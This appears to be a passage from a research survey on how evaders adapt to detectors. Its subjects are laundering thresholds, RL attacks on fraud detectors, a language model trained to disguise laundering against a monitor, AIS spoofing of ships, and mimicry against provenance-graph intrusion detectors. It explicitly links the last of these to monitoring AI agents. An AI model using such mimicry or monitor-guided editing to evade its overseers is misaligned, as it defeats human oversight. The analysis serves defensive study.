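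The result is some evidence that these two thresholds had not leaked, but it doesn't show that launderers were absent or that the bank was catching them. Launderers could have used other kinds of payment or stayed far below any plausible threshold, or there may have been too few of them to detect. Laundering makes up about 0.1% of payments in IBM's synthetic data. If the real share is similar, every launderer in the smaller dataset could have been splitting payments without the test detecting it.

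The test may also be less sensitive on real payments than on simulated ones. For the rarer payment type, ζ was −1.0% in one version and −3.2% in the other. Negative values this large suggest that the curve fitted the real payments poorly around the threshold. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of payments raised ζ by only 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a similar amount of smurfing at Spar Nord could have left ζ below zero. The curve fitted the more common payment type better, so the null result for that type is more convincing.

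### When everyone knows the threshold

People adapt when a threshold is public. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges check customers' identities for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros and above. Nershi (2020), in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, collected trades from July and August 2020, just after the deadline for countries to adopt the rule. Bitcoin-for-dollar trades worth 900 to 1,000 dollars were nearly six times as common as a fitted curve predicted. There was no such excess just below 700 or 1,300 dollars, where no rule set a threshold.

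One British exchange applied the 1,000-euro limit to all trades for government-issued currency. Its customers' dollar trades clustered around 1,115 dollars, just below the average dollar value of 1,000 euros at the time. Trades between cryptocurrencies, which didn't trigger the check, didn't cluster around 1,000 euros, so a preference for round numbers seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

Nershi points out that avoiding the check is not necessarily criminal, since some customers may just want privacy. The excess also varied widely between exchanges and was not significant at those in the United States. The contrast with Spar Nord fits the idea that secrecy works, but the two cases also differ in other ways. For example, splitting a cryptocurrency trade takes only a few clicks, and many ordinary customers may have done it.

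### How laundering networks changed after 2015

Launderers can also respond by reorganising. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* (Gerbrands, Unger and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened in the Netherlands after the European Union announced stricter rules in May 2015. The researchers started from randomly chosen suspicious transactions and used government records to build a graph of people and companies for each year from 2005 to 2019, with edges for family ties, jobs, ownership and shared bank accounts. An algorithm then divided each year's graph into tightly connected clusters. Police and court records showed which clusters involved laundering, which involved only other crimes and which had no known crime.

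The comparison with crime-free clusters matters because all clusters grew after 2015:

| Change after 2015 | No known crime | Other crime | Laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and companies per cluster | +2.8 | +6.9 | +8.3 |
| Companies per cluster | +0.6 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Direct contacts per person or company | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

The number of nationalities also rose in laundering clusters, but it rose more in clusters with other crimes, so the increase may have little to do with laundering rules. The growth in companies is more specific to laundering, though it was partly a recovery from the financial crisis, when laundering clusters lost companies. The growth returned these clusters to about their earlier number of companies.

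The sample is small, with 7 to 17 laundering clusters in any year, and includes only detected crime. Gerbrands and colleagues also acknowledge that other events in 2015 could have had the same effect. They think that stricter rules made laundering more complicated, so launderers specialised and had to work with more people. If so, adapting added risk, because every new contact could be caught or talk. A larger network may also give a graph-based detector more to find, if the bank can see the connections.

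### Programs that learn from rejected payments

The gangs in these records took years to work out their responses, but a program that can try payments and see which ones succeed might find a way past a detector much faster. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built such a program for card fraud using reinforcement learning, which improves a program's choices by rewarding good outcomes.

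In one attack on fraud detectors, the data behind each payment is divided into three groups: features the fraudster chooses, such as the amount; features the fraudster knows but can't change; and hidden features, which usually include the past behaviour of the card and of the shop's payment terminal. For each stolen card, a program picks values for the features it controls and submits a payment. It gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, then shifts its future choices towards those that worked.

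Someone attacking an image classifier can test many variations before using one. For a card fraudster, every test is a real fraud, and a rejected payment also blocks the card. The fraudster's program therefore has to balance trying new approaches against repeating ones that have worked.

Lunghi and colleagues tested it on simulated card payments, with a random forest and a neural network as the detectors. Without adaptation, fewer than one in five frauds got past either of them. The table shows the average share of the program's frauds that succeeded:

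| Detector and attacker | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, attacker controls all features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, card and terminal history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, attacker controls all features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, card and terminal history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% |

Hiding the history almost stopped the program from learning to beat the random forest, but did nothing to protect the neural network. A graph-based detector also uses information that a fraudster can't see, such as the behaviour of accounts several steps away. These results suggest that such information can help a lot, but only if the detector weights it heavily enough that the fraudster's own choices can't cancel it out.

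Learning was also not always best. When the attacker controlled all the features, a simpler program that copied the statistics of 1,000 ordinary payments got 85% of its frauds past the random forest, without any feedback. The learning program was more useful where the attacker had little control. On real European card payments, with a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, it got 64% of its first 4,000 frauds past a random forest, compared with 34% for the best copying method.

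The experiment made fraud harder than it would be in practice in some ways and easier in others. The detectors were trained on data that was half fraud, and the random forest would flag about 4% of honest payments, more than any card company could tolerate. A realistic threshold would let more fraud through. But the fraudster also had an unlimited supply of stolen cards and faced a detector that never changed during the attack. In the 15% case, the first 300 attempts would produce 45 successful frauds and 255 blocked cards.

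### Training an editor for whole laundering schemes

Card fraud involves single payments, but a laundering scheme has many. TransXion, the synthetic benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes laundering that a language model learned to disguise. The model receives the graph of one scheme and proposes changes such as adding an intermediary. A monitor, which is a detector that has already finished training, scores the graph before and after each change. The reward for a change is

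$$R = R_{\text{valid}} + \lambda\,(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}})$$

where *S* combines the monitor's F1, ROC-AUC and average precision, λ sets how much the monitor's result counts and $R_{\text{valid}}$ penalises changes that make no sense. The editor therefore earns more when the monitor does worse.

The editor makes several attempts at each scheme, and training compares them. Suppose four attempts earn total rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.019, so the attempts get relative scores of −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first two less likely. The number of parameters it adjusts is only about 0.07% of the number in the language model, so this kind of training takes fairly little compute.

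TransXion is much harder for detectors than IBM's data, but disguised laundering is only one of the differences. Its accounts also have profiles with details such as the owner's background and typical spending, and the simulated customers behave according to them. Average precision gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters:

| | Multi-GIN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's data, original laundering | 0.64 | 0.38 |
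| IBM's data, laundering edited with the monitor's feedback | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TransXion, payments only | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| TransXion, payments and profiles | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The first two rows use the same background payments, so the drop between them comes from the editing. For Multi-GIN this drop is 0.13, about a third of the total drop of 0.35 from IBM's original data to TransXion. For XGBoost the share is about a quarter. When a tree-based monitor guided the edits, Multi-GIN's drop was 0.21, or about 60% of the total. These shares are rough, because the edits may have a larger or smaller effect against different background payments.

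Giving the detectors the profiles recovers only 0.03 for either, so the lack of profile data explains little of the difficulty. The profiles could still matter by making honest customers' behaviour more varied. Chen and colleagues also insert each laundering scheme into accounts whose usual activity suits the role, which itself helps disguise the laundering. A real gang can't choose freely among a bank's customers, although one that recruits mules has some choice. The experiments don't include a version of TransXion with unedited laundering, which would separate these effects.

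### Whether criminals already use AI this way

Criminals use AI for several purposes, only some of which concern the payments themselves. *FATF warnings on risks of cyber enabled fraud*, from the law firm CMS, describes fraudsters using AI and deepfakes to improve their scams. *FATF Publications*, a notice to businesses from Singapore's Ministry of Law, reports a rising trend in AI-enabled deepfakes. According to *FATF Horizon Scan*, from the law firm TLT, criminals can now get easy-to-use kits that produce fakes good enough to fool the facial recognition that some firms use to check new customers. Scams generate illicit money and fake identities provide accounts to move it through, but neither requires AI to decide how much to send, when or to whom.

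Evidence for that last use, making transfers look ordinary, is much weaker. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* describes itself as a forward-looking study of current and potential risks. Swain (2026), summarising it in an Indian newspaper, writes that criminals can exploit predictive AI to get around banks' systems for detecting suspicious transactions. That claim and the warning in PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* are both about what could happen. TLT's head of risk and financial crime goes further, saying that organised networks "automate multi-stage laundering", but the comment names no network, and automating transfers is not the same as using AI to make them look ordinary.

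None of these statements describes a case in which launderers used AI to shape payments to get past a detector. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against such use, because a successful attempt would look like ordinary business to the bank. Proof would more likely come from a seized computer, a cooperating witness or an AI company's records of how customers used its models.

AI may already help evaders indirectly by lowering their costs. If deepfakes make it cheaper to open accounts under false names, more gangs can afford a plan that needs fifty accounts. AI could also make planning easier, but for most launderers the main burdens are probably paying the people and companies they use and the risk that one of those people talks.

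### Slow feedback and lost accounts

A program that learns from its attempts needs feedback on whether each one worked, and this is much harder to get in money laundering than in card fraud. A bank may review a suspicious transfer weeks later and report it to the authorities without telling the customer. The launderer's program would record that transfer as a success and learn to make more like it.

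A launderer who changes a scheme without feedback risks making it easier to detect, as the language model's unguided edits made laundering easier for XGBoost to detect. Training a detector to practise on requires labelled examples of laundering, and Lunghi and colleagues expect that card fraudsters would struggle to get labelled data. Public synthetic data is easy to obtain, but detectors trained on it may behave quite differently from a bank's.

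Each failure also uses up an account. A program that needs hundreds of attempts would be little use to a gang with forty mules, but a criminal service that moves money for many gangs could combine their experience. Similarly, in Ghalme and colleagues' study, loan applicants with more connections had more outcomes to learn from. Large organisations would therefore probably benefit from such programs before small ones.

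### What retraining does to the contest

Retraining a detector can make some of an evader's knowledge useless. The card fraud results give a rough idea of how often a bank would need to retrain. If the program had to start again with each new version, retraining a random forest after every 1,000 frauds would hold the program's average success rate to 37% instead of 75%, and retraining after every 300 would hold it to 15%. The neural network would need more frequent retraining, because 72% of the first 300 frauds already got past it. These figures are the best case for the bank, since a new version usually resembles the old one and the program could reuse its earlier results.

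Retraining also depends on finding the new fraud first. Lunghi and colleagues expect that updates may come too slowly to stop a fast attack, although fraudsters may later find that their methods no longer work. Frequent retraining can make detection worse, because the newest fraud is the least likely to be correctly labelled yet.

The other danger is catastrophic forgetting, where a model updated on new tactics gets worse at detecting old ones. Training from scratch on all past data would avoid this, but Deprez and colleagues point out that banks have limited computing budgets and that regulations restrict how much data they can keep and for how long. Their paper reviews three other ways to limit forgetting. Replay mixes some old cases into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for detecting old tactics. The third approach reserves separate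 parts of the network for different tactics. Replay needs old customer data that a bank may have to delete, and the model can fit the few saved cases too closely.

All three help against an evader who returns to an old tactic, but none prepares the detector for a new one. Hardt and colleagues' method is meant to address new tactics by predicting how people would respond to a rule before the institution adopts it. The method requires an estimate of what each change in behavior would cost them, and banks know little about how much launderers spend on mules, companies and delays.

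## Vessel networks: false positions, silence and changed identities

Maritime authorities get much of what they know about a ship from the ship itself, whereas a bank keeps its own record of its customers' payments. Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which international rules require on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. Engineers designed AIS to prevent collisions, not to catch offenders. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocol has no way to verify who sent a message.

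### From broadcasts to tracks and graphs

A moving ship broadcasts a report every 2 to 10 seconds, and an anchored one about every three minutes. Each report carries an identity number, the MMSI, and monitoring software joins all reports with the same number into a track.

*GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues, 2019) describes an early neural network that scores such tracks. It splits a track wherever reports stop for more than two hours and estimates one position for every ten minutes. It then rounds positions to about 1 km, speeds to 1 knot (1.85 km per hour) and courses to 5 degrees. The network learns how probable each position and movement is, given the ones before it. Ships are harder to predict in some waters, so the detector compares each probability with others from the same area and treats a report as odd if its probability is in the lowest 10%.

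One odd report means little, so the detector looks for stretches with too many of them. For a stretch of *n* reports with *k* odd ones, it calculates

$$\mathrm{NFA} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

where *T* is the number of reports in the whole track and *p* is 0.1. The result is roughly how many such stretches to expect by chance, and a low enough value raises an alarm. A four-hour track has 24 reports and 300 possible stretches. Six odd reports in a row give 0.0003, but three odd ones out of six give 4.8, so a ship can behave a little strangely now and then without consequences.

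Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector on cargo ships and tankers off Brittany. It flagged 25 tracks, and AIS experts considered only one a false alarm. Nobody knew how many suspicious tracks the data contained, so the test could not measure how many the detector missed.

*Leveraging Graph and Deep Learning Uncertainties to Detect Anomalous Trajectories* (Singh, Fowdur and colleagues, 2021) turns ship tracks into a graph. The method reduces each track to its start, end and turning points, and groups nearby turning points from many ships into nodes. It draws an edge from one node to another if a large enough share of the ships leaving the first go directly to the second. These edges represent sea lanes, and a ship's distance from its lane can serve as an anomaly score. Singh and colleagues note that this score misses ships that manoeuvre strangely inside a lane, so they also trained a network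 to predict movement along each lane. Lanes are less useful for fishing boats. Nguyen and colleagues report that 10% to 60% of the tracks in an area typically fit no route.

Newer detectors still use route graphs. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) covers the navigable parts of the Baltic with a network of feasible routes and compares each voyage with it. Its features include how direct the voyage was, how far it strayed from the usual path and how close it came to submarine cables. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.837, but the researchers had made the anomalies by distorting real tracks. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) also uses artificial anomalies, generated by formula. In one type, a ship drifts off course for the first two-thirds of the anomaly and returns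 smoothly during the last third. Such injected anomalies may not resemble what a real evader does.

Routes are only one of the graphs an analyst can build:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | What a detector can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | Ports | Voyages between them | Port calls that are unusual for this ship or cargo |
| Routes | Turning points | Sea lanes | Distance from the lane, odd speeds and turns |
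| Encounters | Ships | Two ships staying close together at low speed | Possible cargo transfers, contact with known offenders |
| Ownership | Ships, companies, people | Ownership and management | Links to sanctioned owners |

All but the ownership graph usually start from AIS, so a false report can alter three graphs at once.

### What a ship's operator can change

| Change | Effect on the graphs | Main cost |
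|---|---|---|
| Stop broadcasting | Port calls and encounters during the gap disappear | Suspicion from insurers and ports, higher risk of collision |
| Report a false position | A false voyage replaces the real one, and encounters disappear or appear elsewhere | Preparing a believable track that an outside image could contradict |
| Report a false identity | One ship's history splits between several nodes, or two ships merge into one | Details such as name and flag may no longer match |
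| Meet ships through an intermediary | Two edges replace the direct one | Fuel, time and another crew |
| Change the owner on paper | The link to the real owner disappears | Fees for companies and people to run them |

Sending a false report takes seconds and little money, while changing the meeting place requires a real voyage. An operator weighing the time and expense against the risk of detection faces the same trade-off as a launderer.

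Hidden owners may be the hardest to recover from a graph. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) tries to predict concealed ownership links of offshore companies in leaked documents. For isolated owners, who make up most of the data, the predictions were no better than chance, and a trained GNN did no better than a simpler method. The study is not specifically about ships, but a tanker owned by a new company with no other assets would pose the same problem.

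### Ships that go silent

*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) estimates that disabled AIS hides up to 6% of commercial fishing vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. The hot spots include the edges of Argentine and West African waters. Global Seafood Alliance's *More than 40 percent of the total hours obscured* reports that some crews may have legitimate reasons to switch AIS off, while others appear to be hiding illegal activity.

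Many more vessels never appear in public tracking. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with ships' broadcasts and found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, and that 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity was missing from public tracking. The images covered about 15% of the ocean's surface, where more than 75% of industrial activity takes place, according to an article carried by the fishworkers' organisation ICSF.

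Many boats have no duty to broadcast, so being untracked is not evidence of evasion. A ship that switches off its transmitter leaves a gap in its node's history, which a detector can score, but a boat that has never broadcast has no node in the graph.

Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as a ship sailing out of the receiver's range. Singh and Heymann (2020), in *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*, trained a neural network to distinguish these from deliberate gaps and reported 99.9% accuracy. The data contained no confirmed case of a crew switching off AIS. They labelled a two-minute sample as a gap if more than 90% of the expected reports were missing, and as a reception problem if the ship was also more than 40 nautical miles from the receiver. They made nearly all the gap samples artificially by deleting reports. The network received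 both the reports and the distance, so it could score almost perfectly by learning these two rules. A crew could avoid being flagged by waiting until the ship was more than 40 nautical miles from the receiver before switching off AIS.

A ship can travel only so far during a gap, which limits where it could have gone before it reappeared. *Sea-cret Agents* (2025) describes a method that predicts the areas a ship probably passed through while its position was unknown. The researchers tested it by hiding part of a track. When the hidden part began where a ship's signal had stopped or its position had frozen, the median F1 was at most 0.07 lower than when they hid the middle of the track. The method produces a set of areas to search, so an authority still needs a plane, a patrol boat or an image to find out what happened there.

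### Interference that moves innocent ships

A ship can also report a false position without anyone on board intending it. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. Receivers on nearby ships calculate wrong positions from these signals, and AIS then broadcasts those positions. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, September 2026) presents the first global measurement of GPS spoofing of ships, using data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

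Their method first examines each ship alone and then compares ships with each other:

1. Predict the ship's next position from its recent movement, assuming that it keeps its speed and heading.
2. Mark a report if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, lies on land or implies a speed above 60 knots.
3. Start an episode when at least 70% of the reports in half an hour have marks, and end it after two hours without any.
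4. Draw a line from the ship's last normal position before the episode to its first normal position afterwards.
5. Find places where many such lines from different ships cross within about 50 km of each other.
6. Remove ships whose episodes never coincide with another ship's in place and time, and keep the areas where the anomalies persist or return.

This produced 31 zones and 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. Most episodes lasted less than an hour. Outside evidence, such as incident reports or the dates of military strikes, supports GPS spoofing in 13 of the zones. Another nine show a distinctive pattern without outside confirmation, and the evidence for the remaining nine is weaker. Off the Gaza coast, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. In the Gulf of Mexico, the reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped at the same time on 31 December. In January 2025, ships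 near Port Sudan reported positions along a straight line. That line matched, to the fifth decimal of latitude, the false track of the container ship *MSC Antonia* before it ran aground that May.

Comparing ships separates interference from deliberate falsification. In the median zone, the affected ships sailed under 30 flags and belonged to five types, and 72% of them followed the same pattern of displacement. So many unrelated operators are unlikely to have agreed to falsify their positions in the same way. Raymaker and colleagues also ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1% of vessels in the median port and less than 1% in every port. Most of these false alarms came from faulty transmitters or several ships using one identity number.

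A detector that scores one ship at a time would flag the ships in all 31 zones as suspicious. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) points out that most AIS studies score ships individually and so can't recognise an anomaly that many ships share. Ordinary data errors cause more false alarms. Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, found Baltic tankers listed as "moored" at positions in the open sea, some with a recorded speed of 102 knots. AIS uses 102.3 knots to mean that no speed is available, which probably explains the speed but not the location.

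The number of affected ships depends heavily on how strict the rule is. Raymaker and colleagues count 13 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico zone if each must have a full episode, but 1,196 if a single bad report is enough. The locations of the zones are more reliable than the number of ships in them. When the researchers varied the 5 km limit from 2 to 10 km, they recovered all 31 zones at every setting.

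The comparison between ships could also protect an evader. If a tanker falsified its position inside an active zone, its false reports might coincide with those of genuine victims, and the method would count it as a victim too. Raymaker and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that the method misses displacements under 5 km and episodes shorter than 30 minutes. A smooth false track could be much more than 5 km from the ship's true position and still not be flagged, because the method compares each report with the ship's previous reports, not with that true position.

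### Why sanctioned tankers keep broadcasting

Raymaker and colleagues checked the ships with false positions against US, EU and UK sanctions lists and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels, mostly oil tankers, that were probably falsifying their own reports. The range is wide for the same reason as in the Gulf of Mexico, and the upper figure may include ships that only had a faulty transmitter.

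The main example is the *Hyperion*, a tanker that several governments sanctioned between January and July 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Around the time of its voyages to China, it reported circular tracks on land near Vladivostok. Other ships in the same waters did not, so regional interference is unlikely. Some of these reports may predate the sanctions, since the data ends in early February 2025.

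Switching off AIS would be simpler than reporting false positions, but insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships treat silence as a warning sign. A tanker that carries sanctioned oil still needs insurance and somewhere to dock. By reporting false positions, it can broadcast continuously while hiding a port call. The *Hyperion* needed to do this only near ports. Harbour staff can see the ship, so the false reports are meant for people far away, such as regulators and commodity traders who follow tankers by satellite.

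False identity numbers make enforcement harder still. Some sanctioned tankers switched between real and false identities, and other ships used the numbers of sanctioned ones. An investigator who sees a sanctioned tanker's number may therefore be looking at a different ship.

The *Hyperion*'s false position was a careless choice, because a position on land is easy to recognise as false. A tanker that reported an ordinary voyage at sea would probably not be among the 16 to 215, so more sanctioned tankers could be falsifying their positions.

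### Evidence the ship does not control

Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, but their images show more detail. Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024) reports that Paolo and colleagues used both radar and optical images, from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites. An image shows where a ship is and roughly how long it is, but usually not its name, so software has to match the ships in the image to AIS reports.

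Graphs can help with this matching. *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Network-Inspired Vessel Identification and Tracking for UAV-Based Maritime Surveillance* (2026) matches AIS tracks to tracks from a drone's camera. Its network compares the ships' movements and relative positions, which remains useful even when the drone's own movement shifts the whole picture. A ship that reports a false position may leave both its AIS track and its video track without a match.

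The radio signal can also show that a ship's reported position is false. A shore station normally receives AIS from up to about 40 nautical miles away, so a ship whose signal it receives clearly is unlikely to be 200 miles out. Satellites flying in a group can locate a transmitter more precisely by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. This works only while the ship is transmitting, but a ship with AIS off may still be emitting signals from its navigation radar.

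Abdul Razak and colleagues use the signal to check identity. Small imperfections in each transmitter's hardware distort its signal, and the sender can't remove this fingerprint by editing the message. For each broadcast, their detector measures the distance to the known fingerprints and calculates *p*, the share of genuine broadcasts that lie even further away. It then updates a running total:

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\ g_{t-1} + \ln\frac{0.095}{p_t}\right)$$

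A typical broadcast with *p* = 0.5 lowers the total by 1.66, and an unusual one with *p* = 0.02 raises it by 1.56. With an alarm threshold of 37, about what the researchers used, 24 such broadcasts in a row would trigger an alarm. A moving ship sends that many in one to four minutes.

The researchers recorded ships in the Bosphorus over 13 days. The detector learned the fingerprints of 35 vessels and, at least ten days later, recognised 88.8% of unknown transmitters as unknown, with 5.3% false alarms. It was even better at detecting a known ship that used another known ship's number, with a ROC-AUC of 0.991. However, it would miss a tanker that reports a false position under its own number, because the transmitter matches the number.

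Fingerprints drift, and keeping the original threshold would have raised the false alarm rate to 20.9%. The researchers therefore reset it using recent traffic, which they assume is genuine. If an impostor were already transmitting during that period, the new threshold would be too high, so this step is open to a poisoning attack. The researchers used only one receiver and did not test an attacker who copies or replays another ship's fingerprint.

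Port records can confirm where a ship loaded and which documents it showed. They are most useful when the port has no stake in the trade, because a port that earns money from sanctioned oil has little reason to share them with the governments that imposed the sanctions.

### A false track that a radar image exposes

Suppose a tanker's crew wants to hide a visit to an oil terminal. At midnight, the tanker is sailing north in a busy lane, 48 nautical miles south of a common anchorage and 48 nautical miles west of the terminal. At 12 knots, it reaches the terminal at 04:00, loads for 20 hours and 20 minutes, and then sails 68 nautical miles to the anchorage, arriving at 06:00 the next day.

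Meanwhile, its AIS broadcasts show it staying in the lane, reaching the anchorage at 04:00 and waiting there for 26 hours. The operator copied this track, with small changes, from a tanker that made the trip a month earlier. The real and reported positions match at the start and end, so the track never jumps.

The ship passes the checks from the global measurement. Between midnight and 04:00 it reports a steady 12 knots and moves 2 nautical miles every ten minutes, exactly as predicted. It never crosses land or exceeds 60 knots. GeoTrackNet probably wouldn't flag it either, since the track resembles those it was trained on. If three well-spaced reports out of 24 fall in the lowest 10%, the smallest NFA for any stretch is 30, far above the level that triggers an alarm. A day at anchor is normal for a tanker.

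At 10:00 a radar satellite passes over both places:

| | AIS reports | Radar image |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 20 large ships, including the tanker | 19 large ships |
| Terminal | No ships | One ship about 250 metres long |

The ship at the terminal is 68 nautical miles (126 km) from the tanker's reported position, far more than any timing or matching error could explain. This doesn't prove that the ship is the tanker. Unmatched ships are common because so much transport and energy activity is missing from public tracking, and radar can miss a ship that is at its reported position. But the ship and the tanker are the same length, and the tanker doesn't appear at its reported position in the same image. Investigators therefore have good reason to request an optical image or the terminal's records.

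The operator could place another tanker at the anchorage with its AIS off, so that radar detects a ship there. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) considers a similar trick, in which an object of the right size accompanies a false AIS signal, and judges it difficult and of little practical benefit. Here it would also occupy a second tanker for a day, and the ship at the terminal would still have no matching report.

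An operator can more easily evade detection by loading when no satellite is imaging the terminal. If one radar image covers the terminal every six days, and the operator doesn't know when, the chance that it falls within the 20 hours of loading is about 14%. An operator who knows the schedule could reduce this to zero. Radar images therefore provide strong evidence when they exist, but authorities need frequent coverage to rely on them.

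### How much has anyone tested directly?

Few studies appear to test vessel detectors with computed attacks like those used on laundering detectors. The closest, *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), concerns uncrewed attack boats disguised as fishing or leisure craft. It doesn't use a graph, but it includes an attacker who knows the detector.

Reifschneider's defence uses a camera on shore to identify the type of boat and radar to measure how it moves. An alarm sounds if a boat moves in a way that is unusual for its apparent type. For leisure boats, the limits are a speed of 21.9 knots and a closing rate (how fast the boat approaches the protected site) of 10.9 knots. To test the defence, Reifschneider took real approaches by harmless boats from AIS data and replaced the last part of each approach with a simulated attack.

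When a disguised leisure boat headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of attacks, while the speed check flagged only about 12%. An attacker who knows the limits can approach at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the boat closes on the site at 20 × cos 60° = 10 knots and stays under both limits. Detection fell to 27%, and many of those alarms would also have sounded for the original harmless boat.

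This evasion slows the attacker. From 6 nautical miles out, the angled approach takes 34 minutes, compared with about 17 for a straight run at the same speed. The attacker can shorten the trip somewhat by turning towards the site for the last nautical mile. With this turn, the checks flagged 92% of attacks that began within 4 nautical miles, but the median warning was only half a minute. At least one of the two checks was also set off by 12.3% of genuine leisure boats.

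The defence limits the attacker because radar measures the boat's real movement. Reifschneider notes that detectors which compare a ship's movement with its type usually take both from the same AIS message, so whoever controls the transmitter controls both. The results still need to be confirmed with real radar, because AIS tracks were used in place of radar measurements throughout.

Software that generates realistic ship tracks already exists. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) uses a neural network to produce variations on real routes for testing autonomous ships. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) fills a simulator with tracks from a diffusion model, a kind of AI also used to generate images. Neither method is meant to evade a detector, but an evader could use either to invent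 a track instead of copying one. But copying is easy, so generated tracks might add little unless a detector searched for near-duplicates of old voyages.

Road traffic research has gone further. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) computes paths for one car that lead a self-driving car to expect no collision when there will be one. A similar test for ships would compute false AIS tracks that still let the real ship make its port call and rejoin its reported position in time. Without such tests, judgements about how well AIS detectors resist evasion are inferred from known cases, mostly ships like the *Hyperion* that hid poorly.

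## Imitating normal activity in computer audit records

A program on a well-secured computer cannot misreport what it does, because the operating system carries out every file access and network connection for it and can record each one in an audit log. An intruder who cannot alter that log leaves true records of the harmful steps and, like a money launderer, has to surround them with enough ordinary activity that they don't stand out. Security researchers call this mimicry.

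### What a provenance graph records

A provenance graph shows which programs used which files and network connections on a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and connections, and each edge is one request to the operating system, such as reading a file or starting another process.

Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), give an example from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An attack team broke into a computer through a flawed version of the Firefox browser. In simplified form, the attack left these edges:

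| Source | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | connects to | Malicious ad server |
| Firefox | writes | File named "clean" |
| File "clean" | starts as | Process with full control of the computer |
| Process "clean" | connects to | Attacker's server |

Browsers routinely contact ad servers and save files, and many programs connect to the internet, but a path that joins these steps is much rarer. Firefox's child processes normally contact websites and read a few system files, and they don't gain full control of the computer.

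AI agents also act through processes, files and connections, although an agent activity graph would include messages and tool calls too. Intrusion detectors built on provenance graphs are therefore closer to an agent monitor than anything else researchers have tested against evasion. Both record actions rather than intentions, and both watch software that can take thousands of extra actions using almost no resources, whereas a money launderer has to pay for every extra account.

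### From sequences to graphs

Early intrusion detectors examined system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. As Goyal and colleagues recount, one pioneering design learned which short sequences of calls, for example six in a row, each program normally produced, and raised an alert when a new sequence appeared. In 2002, Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could add calls that had no effect, so that the sequences matched those of approved programs while the attack still worked. Later studies repeated and extended this finding, casting doubt on a generation of detectors.

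Provenance graphs seemed to make it harder to hide an attack by imitating normal activity, because extra activity adds edges to the graph but can't remove the path from the malicious server to the attacker's process. The complete graph therefore contains evidence of the intrusion however much activity the attacker adds.

Whole graphs are too large to compare, so a detector reduces each one to a short summary and compares it with summaries of normal activity. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset from DARPA's 2019 exercise that has 69 million edges from six days of activity. An attacker imitating normal activity only has to make the summary look normal, not the whole graph.

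### What the summaries leave out

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors. Three of them show how differently a summary can lose context:

| Detector | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | One short code for the whole graph, built from small fragments | Names of files and programs, and how the fragments connect |
| Unicorn | How often each kind of fragment occurs as the graph grows | Where in the graph each fragment occurred |
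| ProvDetector | A fixed number of the rarest paths, in pieces of up to ten steps | All other paths, and the links between pieces of a long path |

The other two were Pagoda, which also works with paths, and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal graphs and reproduces unfamiliar ones less accurately.

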